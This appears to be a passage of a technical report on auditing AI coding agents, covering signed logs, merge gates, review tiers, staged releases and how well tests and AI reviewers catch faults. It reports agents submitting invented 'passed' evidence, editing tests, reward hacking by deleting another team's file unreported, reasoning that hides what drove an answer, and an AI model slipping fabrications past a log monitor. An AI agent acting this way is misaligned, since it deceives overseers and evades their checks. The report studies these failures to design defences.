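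If nobody kept a copy, the rewritten chain is valid. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that work on genetic sequences, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. An auditor therefore needs to get the latest digest and the number of entries from somewhere the log's administrator cannot alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' tool calls, suggests keeping them in locked storage or a public transparency log.

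Soei, which Khan and Kumar K S built at Intel, provides the best available evidence on the overhead of such a chain. It turns the transcripts that a harness already keeps into a chained ledger. When an agent asks to edit a file, Soei records the request as proposed, then marks it acknowledged, rejected or timed out, so a failed edit does not appear in the history as a finished one.

Khan and Kumar K S ran a prototype on about five months of one developer's work with agents. It reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to a 15.2 MB ledger of 42,398 events. Checking the whole chain took 0.34 seconds on one core of a laptop. A thousand such developers would produce about 15 GB in the same period, which the same laptop could verify in under six minutes, so storage and verification time are not good reasons to go without a chain.

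They also flipped one acknowledgement in the middle of the ledger, and verification detected the change. The mathematics predicts this result, so this single test mainly shows that the program works. The prototype has larger gaps elsewhere. It identifies files by their paths instead of their contents, so it can't prove which version of rate_limit.py a session wrote. It records that a test ran but not whether the test passed. Signed attestations linking its records to commits are still only planned, so a company would also need something like Kainan and Hershman's statement.

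### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman's sample records contain two impossible values. The log's digest of rate_limit.py, taken just after the agent wrote the file, is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The exact model version is dated July 1, 2026, almost three months after the session. Both values are harmless placeholders in an invented example, but a signature over them would still verify, because verification doesn't check whether the signed values are true.

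In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, an open-source coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and then made it falsify that record while it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs with one model left records that lacked tool calls, and nothing in those records showed a gap. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

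Reading more carefully does not help much. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another model flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered copies.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a reader cannot reliably decide some claims about an agent from its log alone. Take the claim that the agent contacted only permitted systems while working on the rate limit. Suppose it made three permitted tool calls and the harness logged all three. Now suppose it also made a fourth call, to the customer database, which the harness left out. The signed logs are identical in the two cases, so any method that reads only the log must give the same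 answer for both, and either "yes" or "no" would be wrong in one of them. The correct verdict is that the claim cannot be decided from the evidence.

The claim that an agent made no forbidden calls is easier to refute than to support. One reliable entry in the database's own log showing that the agent read the customer table would refute it, but supporting it takes a record that would have caught every forbidden call.

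### Moving the recorder out of the agent's reach

Kainan and Hershman propose keeping the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools cannot reach them. This is worth doing because it stops an agent from rewriting its history, but it does less to control what gets recorded in the first place. They offer three ways to capture events: hooks in the harness, the harness's transcript, or a proxy between the harness and the model. The first two still depend on what the harness reports. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a similar design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

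A proxy can write an independent account, and Dai and colleagues measured how well this works. Their system logs all traffic with the model, every program the agent starts and every file that changes. It compares this ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appears only in the ledger is an omission from the record, and anything that appears only in the record is suspect. In 84 runs with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also found SWE-agent's missing tool calls.

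The log of model traffic and the log of programs both matter. In another experiment, a harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model saw it, so the log of model traffic recorded the false result. The log of programs still held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. That code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

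These results are encouraging, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, far less than many factory runs. An AI model that knew the rules also got 35 fabrications past them by repeating genuine sentences from the record, until the researchers changed one line of the check. The ledger cannot show the content of a run's final tool output, because the harness never sends it back to the model.

A company that has adopted the boundaries in Agent Baseline already runs programs that could keep a second record, including the network proxy and the authorization service, but it still needs to know whose action each entry describes. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The auditor cannot blame the agent for the fourth email because a person may have used the same account, but could do so if the agent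 had its own account.

The company still controls all of these recorders, and a customer or a court may not want to trust it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log still requires trust in whoever operates it. The model provider's records can sometimes serve as an independent check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. A company that wants to rely on this check would have to arrange for its provider to keep those copies.

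Logs also need protection against later deletion. A gate detects a missing log at release, but if someone deletes the log a year later, nothing reveals the loss until an auditor asks for it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites control AU-9 from the US government's catalogue of security controls. AU-9 calls for protecting audit records from unauthorized modification and deletion. In practice, that means storage from which even the factory's own administrators cannot remove records early.

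### What to keep, and for how long

A complete log is dangerous to keep because it may contain source code, customer data and working passwords. Khan and Kumar K S found apparent credentials in 1,326 records, of which only 44 were prompts that people had typed. Almost all the rest were the agents' messages and tool calls. A company that collects every log from its factory in one place and prevents their deletion creates an attractive target for thieves.

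Soei avoids the problem by storing no content. A filter drops prompts, messages, reasoning, commands and tool output before anything reaches the ledger, and a search of the finished ledger found no credentials. This greatly limits what an auditor can learn. The ledger shows that the agent ran a command at a certain time and that it succeeded, but not what the command was, so an auditor could not use it to determine whether the agent queried production.

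Keeping only a digest of the log has the same weakness. The digest can only confirm that a copy is genuine, so once the last copy is gone, nobody can use it to learn what the agent did. Kainan and Hershman see it as an advantage that the signed statement survives if privacy law forces the company to delete the log, and the statement's other fields do remain useful. If the original was short, the digest may also expose it. Anyone can recover a phone number from its plain digest by hashing every possible phone number, so a careful design mixes in a secret random value before hashing.

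Encryption allows some compromises. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content by default and lets the company disclose one event at a time. An auditor could then see only the sessions behind a sample of 25 changes, as long as the auditor chooses the sample. *aiAuthZ* deletes the content after a set period but keeps a record that each decision was made and what its outcome was. The chain stays valid because it covers digests of the content rather than the encrypted text. *aiAuthZ* also records the deletion as an entry in the chain.

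The law gives only limited guidance on how long to keep logs. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, subject to data-protection law. The duty starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Kainan and Hershman note that it covers a high-risk system while it is in use and does not automatically extend to the tool that wrote another product's code. Many factories will therefore have to decide for themselves how long to keep logs.

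Keeping records for six months would have covered Microsoft's faulty July update but not a permission error that nobody notices for three years. A reasonable policy would keep the small signed statement for as long as the code runs and the encrypted full log for a year or two. The signed statement should also list the systems the agent reached and the requests that the harness or proxy refused. Kainan and Hershman's version has no standard field for either.

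### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Kainan and Hershman's log stores this text as an event. An investigator who wants to know why the agent chose a bucket of 10 tokens would naturally look there first.

The model's raw reasoning may not be available to log. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral among the providers whose APIs returned it as of March 2026. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used OpenAI models that returned at most a summary, which was empty in 7% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt. A log should therefore record whether the reasoning it contains is the model's own text or a provider's summary.

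Even the raw reasoning text can mislead. In a common experiment, researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt, find cases where the model follows it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports a study with six kinds of hint in which models disclosed that they had used the hint in well under 20% of cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received the answer 4 as a hint and then produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4, although its written working looked like an ordinary calculation.

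Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found reasoning that omitted important parts of a decision in ordinary prompts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A plan for a change across many files probably meets that condition, but a remark about why the agent loosened one test probably doesn't, since the agent could have loosened it without writing anything.

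An auditor can therefore use an agent's written reasoning to find problems, but not to rule them out. If the log mentions relaxing a test because it keeps failing, somebody should look at that test. The auditor still has to compare the old test with the new one even if the log mentions nothing like this, and needs the actual test results even if the log says that all tests passed.

Experiments can give better evidence of causes. Suppose an investigator suspects that an outdated wiki page led the agent to choose a bucket size of 10 tokens. She can run the task many times with the page and many times without it, then compare the bucket sizes. A single rerun would prove little. The comparison is only possible if the log preserved the prompt, the model version and the page as it stood that day. A ledger that stores no content would not have kept the prompt or the page.

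## Design proposals: deciding when evidence is enough to merge or deploy

A complete, signed record can still describe a change that isn't ready, so a person or a program must first decide whether the record supports merging the rate limit into the main branch. Several papers from 2026 propose the same basic rule, which is to treat an agent's "done" as a claim and let the change proceed only when there is fresh evidence about that exact version of the code.

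Agents sometimes claim too much. *Nidus* (2026) describes an agent that submitted invented evidence, marked "passed", for features it had never tested. A gate that checked only for a "passed" record would have let the features through.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) distinguishes hard evidence from soft. Evidence is soft if it depends on something the model wrote being true, and hard if a program can check it without trusting the agent. For example, the agent's message that all order tests pass is soft evidence, while a fresh run of those tests is hard. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) leaves the decision to a verifier that can read the work but not change it, and that refuses in ambiguous cases.

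Evidence can be reliable but prove something other than the claim being checked. In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline at MewDesign, the AI design company where they work. Its deployment service once accepted a request before the running software had changed, so the reply proved that the request had arrived but not that customers had the new version. The pipeline now also checks which version is running and whether it is healthy.

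### From "present" to "authorized"

The most detailed of these designs is the Agile-V Assurance Spine, which Koch published in September 2026. Evidence has to pass six steps before a change can go ahead, and passing one step does not imply passing the next:

| Step | What it means for the rate limit's test results |
|---|---|
| Present | A file of results exists |
| Structurally complete | The file has every required field |
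| Sufficient | With the other evidence, the results establish everything the claim requires |
| Admissible | The results are fresh and concern this exact commit under the current policy |
| Eligible | Everything else this gate needs is in place, including approvals |
| Authorized | A last check, just before the merge, finds that nothing has changed |

To judge sufficiency, Koch gives each source of evidence a profile that lists the properties it can establish. The agent cannot edit these profiles. For a piece of evidence e:

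TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

Here properties(e) is what evidence e is presented as establishing, and Cap(source(e)) is what its source can establish. A program that runs tests can establish that the code gave the right answers for certain inputs, but not that a person approved the code. Koch's strict version rejects an item of evidence if it is presented as establishing anything its source can't, even if the source could support the rest.

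A claim c has a set of required properties, Req(c). The evidence is sufficient if the passing items cover the whole set between them:

Req(c) ⊆ TrustedProps(e₁) ∪ TrustedProps(e₂) ∪ …

Suppose the claim is that no client can place more than 70 orders in any minute. The company requires evidence that the limit works on one server and when requests are spread across four. Unit tests, which check small pieces of code on their own, can establish the first, but only a load test on a copy of the production system can establish the second. Without the load test, the evidence is insufficient no matter how many unit tests pass.

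Koch adds that no evidence for the claim may report a failure or an error. If the load test passes twice and fails once, the claim fails, so an agent cannot get it accepted by rerunning the test until it passes. This is sensible, but it could block many changes if tests sometimes fail at random. Suppose a suite has 500 tests and each fails at random once in 10,000 runs. About 4.9% of suite runs will then contain a false failure, which would block roughly 490 changes a year at a factory that makes 10,000. The company would have to repair its unreliable tests or have someone investigate each failure.

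The criteria also have to stay fixed while the gate applies them. Koch freezes the requirements, acceptance criteria and policy before verification starts. An agent that fails a test may propose a looser one for a later cycle, but it cannot use the looser test to pass the current cycle. This would address StrongDM's early problem, which was that agents could edit the tests as well as the code.

Koch also grades how independent the checker was, from I0 to I4. At I0 the agent checks its own work in the same session, and at I1 it checks its work in a new session. I2 requires a separate reviewer with protected requirements and tests. At I3 the reviewer must also have its own identity and no power to alter the code, the policy or the criteria. I4 requires a separate qualified person, team or organization. A different prompt or model does not by itself raise an AI reviewer to I3.

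The gate writes a receipt for every decision, naming the commit, the policy, the risk level, the claims it admitted or rejected, the approvals, and the reason. If the load-test servers are down and the company needs the rate limit today, someone with the authority can waive the load test for this release, but the receipt must then record the test as "waived", not "passed". An auditor could count the waivers and check who repeatedly grants them.

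The last step is a recheck immediately before the merge. In one indivisible operation, the system confirms that the commit and policy are unchanged, that the approver still has authority, and that nobody has already used the approval. Otherwise an agent could push a new commit in the seconds between the decision and the merge. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MewDesign's pipeline still has this gap.

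Koch has published reference code that passes its own tests, but no results from a working factory.

### One more edit

Suppose the rate limit is ready to merge when the agent decides to change one more line:

| Time | Event | Valid evidence for the current commit |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent finishes commit A | None |
| 14:06 | The tests pass on A | Test results |
| 14:30 | A colleague of Ada's approves A | Test results and approval |
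| 14:34 | The agent edits one line, creating commit B | None |
| 14:35 | The agent asks to merge B, and the gate refuses | None |
| 14:41 | The tests pass on B | Test results |
| 15:10 | The colleague approves B, and the gate allows the merge | Test results and approval |

The edit might correct a spelling mistake in a comment or raise the refill rate from one token a second to ten. The gate does not need to distinguish between the two, because B has a different digest from A in either case.

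Pang and colleagues treat an approval as a single-use receipt. It is valid only if a trusted person issued it, it names the specific target and commit, it covers the requested action, and it is unused and unexpired. An approval to release to a test system does not cover production.

Koch reduces repeated tests and approvals by attaching to each piece of evidence a list of what would invalidate it, such as a change to the source code, the policy, a tool or a model. Ada's approval of the ticket's goal would remain valid after the edit, because the goal did not change. Replacing the model behind the company's reviewing agent would invalidate that agent's review, but not a signed record of how the program was built. When nobody knows what a piece of evidence depends on, the gate has to require more checks.

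Evidence can also go stale when nobody touches the branch. Suppose another team changes how the main branch identifies clients. The rate limit's code is unchanged, but its tests ran against the old main branch. GitHub can already dismiss some stale approvals. *About protected branches* describes a setting that dismisses approvals when someone pushes new commits. With the setting on, a change in the merge base (the point where the branch and the main branch last agreed) can also dismiss them, according to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). A company can therefore turn on a basic form of state binding without buying anything new.

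The same thing happened at MewDesign in July 2026. A change had passed its tests and received approval for the test system when a review led to a new commit. The pipeline invalidated the approval and the old evidence. An hour later, an agent found that the automated checks on the new commit still referred to an earlier state of the target branch, and it stopped without reusing the results. Of the five pull requests that reached the stage of approval for an exact commit, three went on to the test system and two stopped.

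This is one incident at one company, and the system's main designer did the audit. MewDesign's agents write to GitHub through a person's account, so if that person is a trusted approver, an agent could post an approval that appears to come from that person. People still control production releases, which limits the damage this could do.

### Stale evidence and StateSeal

State binding may also stop agents from undoing their own good work. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this at Alibaba Cloud with short Python problems and two small models (7 and 14 billion parameters).

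The 7B model first had to revise each program three times, whether or not the program needed it. When the model had up-to-date test reports, 82.0% of its programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. By the third revision, the model had written a correct program and then made it incorrect in 16% of the attempts.

Next they gave both models programs that were already correct, together with different kinds of evidence. Some programs came with an old failure report from an earlier, faulty version. The 14B model then broke 34 of 135 correct programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. The 7B model broke 12 with the old report and 5 with the current one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One correct program shifted letters by four places in the alphabet. The old report came from a version that shifted them by 12, and the 7B model changed the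 shift back to 12 in all five attempts.

Gao and colleagues then replayed the recorded answers under stricter rules:

| Rule | Correct programs broken by the 7B model | Correct programs broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 19 | 69 |
| Reject evidence about another version | 7 | 35 |
| Also ignore replies that contain no usable code | 2 | 33 |

Each count is out of 675 attempts. The second rule helped the 7B model because the model had sometimes answered only "done", which the system had treated as a new program. Most of the 14B model's remaining failures occurred when it had either no evidence or irrelevant text, so checking the evidence's version could not prevent them. A further set of tests that each new version had to pass before replacing the old one would have caught all 19 of the 7B model's failures and 67 of the 14B model's 69.

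But a replay cannot show what the model would have done after a refusal. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a live trial of 540 attempts with the 7B model, half of them with the rules and extra tests. The guarded agent broke none of 135 correct programs, while the ordinary agent broke 13, but it repaired only 93 of 135 faulty programs, compared with the ordinary agent's 100. The trial missed its target, which included showing that the guard would lower the rate of correct, accepted results by at most five percentage points. The measured drop was three points, but the true drop could plausibly have been as high as 8.5.

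A test on 24 real bugs was even less encouraging. The system accepted only 27 results from 1,152 attempts across four models, mostly because the agents ran out of permitted actions. One model had six wrong patches accepted with the gate and none without it.

Gao and colleagues later wrote a program, StateSeal, to enforce these rules. It passed all 35 of its failure-injection cases, in which they gave it faults such as reused evidence, results from the wrong version and an agent vouching for itself. This is good evidence that StateSeal follows its specification, but not that it improves software.

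The rates should not be applied to the models companies use now, because both small models date from 2024. A current model may detect that a failure report does not match the code, but it would be unwise to assume so, since the larger of the two models did worse with stale reports. The refusal works with any model, because comparing two digests does not depend on how capable the agent is.

### A gate that nothing gets through

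A gate could avoid every bad merge by refusing everything. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, came uncomfortably close to this. Their system lets only one component record progress, and that component rejects any request whose identifiers and digests do not all match. They compared it with simpler arrangements on 20 real GitHub issues, with 30 minutes for each attempt:

| Arrangement | Correct patches | Attempts scored |
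|---|---|---|
| An ordinary coding agent | 14 | 20 |
| A coding agent and an independent reviewing agent | 11 | 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 | 19 |

None of LoopSkill's 19 attempts completed the whole procedure, although seven produced correct patches. In eight, the agent could not submit its patch or report in the required form. Six failed while the system was setting up tasks and identities, three got stuck recovering from uncertain messages, and two broke the rules at the start.

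Zhao and colleagues planned 140 attempts but cut the number to 60 after seeing early results, and therefore call the study exploratory. They did not measure how many bad changes LoopSkill would have let through, so the study shows the overhead of the extra control but not its benefit.

Their diagnosis is still useful. The model had to copy long identifiers, choose between several digests and fill in strict forms, which ordinary code does far more reliably. They would keep the checks but have the harness fill in these values, so that the model can work on the patch. Thirty minutes may also be too short to judge a system meant for long projects, but a factory that cannot finish small jobs is unlikely to do well with large ones.

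Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) report better results for a similar design in *Proof-or-Stop*. Their system rejected all 18 kinds of tampering they tried on its signed evidence. They also planted faults in 1,800 runs and counted how often the loop carried forward code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened 31 times with a simple loop, 14 times with a reviewer that could not block the work, and twice with the gate. Most of the gate's advantage over the non-blocking reviewer therefore seems to come from making the review binding. The experiment covered 24 tasks and one family of models, and these failures were rare even with the simple loop, at 1.7% of runs.

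### Which changes need a person

Companies already let some changes through without human review, and they mostly choose them by how much harm the change could do.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. For changes by AI agents, RADAR first excludes open-source code, code that falls under Sarbanes-Oxley and code that needs extra reviews. A statistical model then ranks each change by its risk of causing an incident. Agents with a good record may merge changes from the safer half, and others only from the safest fifth. Finally, an AI reviewer has to put every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. A person can still reject approved changes during a set waiting period.

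Agents work from standard instructions for each kind of task, and Meta judges each set of instructions separately. A set qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reversed or rejected them. It also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

Engineers reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so they should do better whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues conclude that loosening the risk threshold did not reduce safety, but they don't report separate failure rates from before and after. Each organization within Meta can set its own threshold. One has in effect switched off the risk ranking for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

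Vercel, which hosts websites, uses a language model to sort changes by risk. Changes to logins, payments, security, data integrity and infrastructure are high risk and need human review, while changes to styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off are low risk. Vercel reports in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that 671 low-risk changes skipped review and none had to be reversed. The only change that caused an incident was one the model had marked high risk and a person had approved.

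Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if reversals exceeded three times their usual rate, which is good practice. Its security argument is weaker. An attacker who fools the model could get a dangerous change labelled as low risk, but Vercel claims that a successful attack would at worst get one low-risk change approved. The company's fixed rules give better protection against this attack, because a person must approve changes to protected files whatever the model decides.

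Treating changes to tests as low risk is also questionable, since an agent could weaken a test in one change and exploit the gap in the next. Meta is more careful and bars agents' instruction sets with "test" in their names from automatic merging.

At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, AI approves 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* explains that the reviewing agent refuses large changes and asks for smaller ones. Small changes are easier to understand and reverse, but a size limit could lead agents to split one risky change into several that look harmless. The engineer who ships a change must still watch it in production and be ready to undo it. Intercom consulted its auditor before expanding the system.

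These policies suggest three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine evidence alone | Documentation, styling, removal of unused code | Passing tests and an independent AI review of the exact commit, with people checking a random sample later |
| One person | New features, edits to tests, the rate limit | The same evidence, plus approval by someone who did not make the change |
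| People at merge and release | Logins, payments, accounting code, database migrations, agents' permissions | The same evidence and approval, plus a human decision to deploy |

The rate limit needs a person to review it even though it might be only 30 lines long, because a mistake could turn away paying customers. If the order code falls under Sarbanes-Oxley, it may belong in the top tier.

The rules that assign changes to tiers need protection too. Otherwise, an agent could move its own work into the lowest tier by editing one file. Stark describes a policy at the software company Ona that requires the head of product design and engineering to approve any edit to the criteria or to the reviewing agent's prompt. Ona also treats a change of AI model as a material change to the policy.

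### Staged release and rollback

A change that passes the merge gate can still be released gradually. In a canary release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and watches what happens before expanding the release. What this can reveal depends on how many people use the new version and what they do with it. If a fault spoils one order in 1,000, the chance that it will show up at least once is only 39% in a canary release that handles 500 orders, but 95% in one that handles 3,000.

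Some faults cannot appear in a canary. Suppose the company installs the faulty rate limit on one of its four servers. That server correctly accepts no more than 70 orders a minute from a client, so the limit seems to work. The fault appears only when all four servers run the new code and someone adds up the orders they accept from the same client.

Willison (2025) quotes Google's report on a June 2025 outage that began with new code for checking quotas, which are limits on use. Google had released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread around the world within seconds, and the quota checks failed. The new code had no switch to turn it on gradually.

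In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) considers configuration changes more frightening than code changes, and data changes the most frightening. A factory should therefore apply its gates to all three. If the bucket size is in a settings file, an agent could change it from 10 to 0 and stop every order without editing any code.

For the rate limit, a trial run without enforcement would be safer than a canary. The code would accept every order and record the ones it would have rejected. After a week, the company would know whether any large customers had exceeded the limit. Adding up the records from all four servers would also expose the fault with the buckets.

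*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for every canary to have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop it. The paper is about agents that modify themselves, but the advice suits any release. In this example, once enforcement starts, a program might switch the limit off if it rejects more than 0.5% of orders for five minutes, and the engineer on call could switch it off at any time. The record should include both versions' digests, the number of orders affected and the reason for any rollback.

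The harder a change is to undo, the more evidence a company should require before releasing it. Rollback restores the old code, but it does not bring back orders that customers placed elsewhere and may not recover data that a faulty migration deleted.

### When the criteria are wrong

The faulty rate limit could pass all six of Koch's steps if the ticket had only its original two acceptance checks. The tests would be real and recent, the approval would name the right commit, and the receipt would be accurate. Koch states that the design does not cover incorrect requirements.

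The same problem occurred in practice when Gao and colleagues' gate accepted six wrong patches. A gate can even make things worse if people see its receipt and stop looking for faults its criteria do not cover.

A gate with poor criteria still has some value, because it can block untested code and expired approvals, and it records the exact criteria the company used. If the rate limit fails, an investigator can see that nobody asked for a test on four servers. Koch would turn such a discovery into a proposed rule, have someone with authority review it, try it on separate cases and apply it to later changes. The next ticket that stores anything in a server's memory would then need a test on several servers.

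That helps only after the first failure. To prevent the first one, somebody who knows how production works has to help write the criteria before the agent starts. The company could also require certain checks for every change of a given kind, even if the ticket doesn't mention them. For code that counts orders, it could always require a load test on a copy of the production system, which would have caught this fault.

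## Experiments: how well tests, AI reviewers and human reviewers catch bad changes

A load test would have caught the faulty rate limit, but companies can't run every possible test on every change, so they need to know how well each kind of check works. A check's miss rate is the share of bad changes it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good changes it blocks. Experimenters can estimate both rates by applying the check to changes they already know to be good or bad.

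### Tests the agent writes

When an agent's own tests pass, the code has done what the agent expected in the cases the agent chose. If the agent misread the ticket, its tests probably repeat the misreading.

Even the acceptance checks in the rate-limit ticket can miss a serious mistake. One check sends a burst of requests and passes if the first 10 succeed and the next one fails. If the agent sets the refill rate to 10 tokens a second instead of one, the check still passes, because a fast burst ends before the bucket refills. But a client can now place 10 + 10 × 60 = 610 orders in a minute instead of 70.

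Mutation testing can find gaps like this. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a 1 with a 10, and reruns the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they don't check that part of the code. A company can run this on an agent's tests without knowing the agent's reasoning.

An agent can also pass the tests after working carelessly. Khan and Kumar K S cite *AgentLens*, which found that in 10.7% of passing runs on a standard benchmark, the agent had repeatedly broken working code, retried blindly or skipped verification. Agents also often leave their last edits unchecked in ordinary working sessions. Code from a careless run may be correct, but passing the tests is weaker evidence that it is.

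An agent may pass a check without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the comparison used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

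In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A check that measured free space would have passed.

The gap between models is wide enough that choosing the model is itself a safeguard. But Gray Swan's scenarios are tests for cheating, so 0.8% is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary tickets.

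### Tests hidden from the agent

An agent can't tailor its code to a test it hasn't seen, so passing a hidden test is better evidence that the code works than passing a visible one. StrongDM kept some of its scenarios outside the codebase for this reason, and Huang and colleagues used hidden tests to find code that passed only the visible tests.

The largest body of evidence on hidden tests comes from benchmarks, which have used them to grade coding models for years. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix. Its change has to pass tests that the original code failed, as well as tests that check that the program's other functions still work. By early 2026 the best models solved about 81% of the problems.

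OpenAI then stopped reporting results on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In an audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

Many of these tests were too strict. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. Other tests covered more than the problem described. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

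Some of the answers were also in the models' training data, because the projects' code and release notes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly specify, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter, which comes from a later version of the software. OpenAI also tested rival models, and every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

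A company's hidden tests can leak in much the same way. If an agent can search the repository's history, it may find the old fix, the discussion of it or the test itself. Moving the test files to another folder doesn't help if earlier commits still contain them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, estimates that about 30% are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one.

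Some of those passes may be correct code that happened to match an overly strict test. Others may be incomplete fixes, because some of the tests barely checked the requested feature. Weak tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones in a software factory, because nobody is alerted when bad code passes. When a strict test blocks good code, the agent gets stuck and somebody eventually investigates.

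### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it. A type checker, for example, can confirm that no part of the program passes text to a function that expects a number. It checks every path through the code, including those that no test runs. Other analysers search for known dangers, such as a password in a file or a database query that includes a customer's raw input. A pass means the analyser found none of the problems it looks for.

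By Rice's theorem, no analyser can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, except when the property is trivial. Any analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes return no answer. Toolmakers often accept some misses, because developers stop reading warnings if too many are false.

Analysers use few enough resources to run on everything an agent writes. Koch describes Semgrep Guardian, which scans each file as the agent saves it and blocks vulnerable patterns, secrets and malicious packages. SonarQube has a set of thresholds for projects that contain AI-written code, including one for duplication. The duplication threshold might have caught some of the damage at 37signals if the agents had copied code, but probably not if each had written its own version of the same idea.

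Under Koch's rules for evidence, an analyser cannot establish that software suits its intended use. A refill rate of 10 is valid, tidy code, and is wrong only because it conflicts with the ticket. Developers and agents can also switch off a warning by adding a comment to the line. A gate should therefore treat any new comment that does this as carefully as an edit to a test.

### Review by another model

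A clean AI review shows that a particular model, given particular instructions and information, reported no problem. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the model misses bad changes and how often it flags good ones.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro provides a comparison of AI and human reviewers, although they judged tests and task descriptions instead of code changes. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could read and run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken.

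The engineers and the agents differed most on weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents were worst at spotting the flaw that lets incomplete code through. The audit cannot show how many flaws both groups missed, because neither reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

A low miss rate can come at the price of a great many false alarms. Two of the models that Dai and colleagues asked to spot altered records show the trade-off. The cautious one flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones, and the suspicious one 85% and 42%. If code reviewers had the same error rates, a factory that makes 10,000 changes a year, 500 of them faulty, would see these results:

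| | Cautious reviewer | Suspicious reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes caught | 245 | 425 |
| Faulty changes missed | 255 | 75 |
| Good changes flagged | 475 | 3,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 10% |

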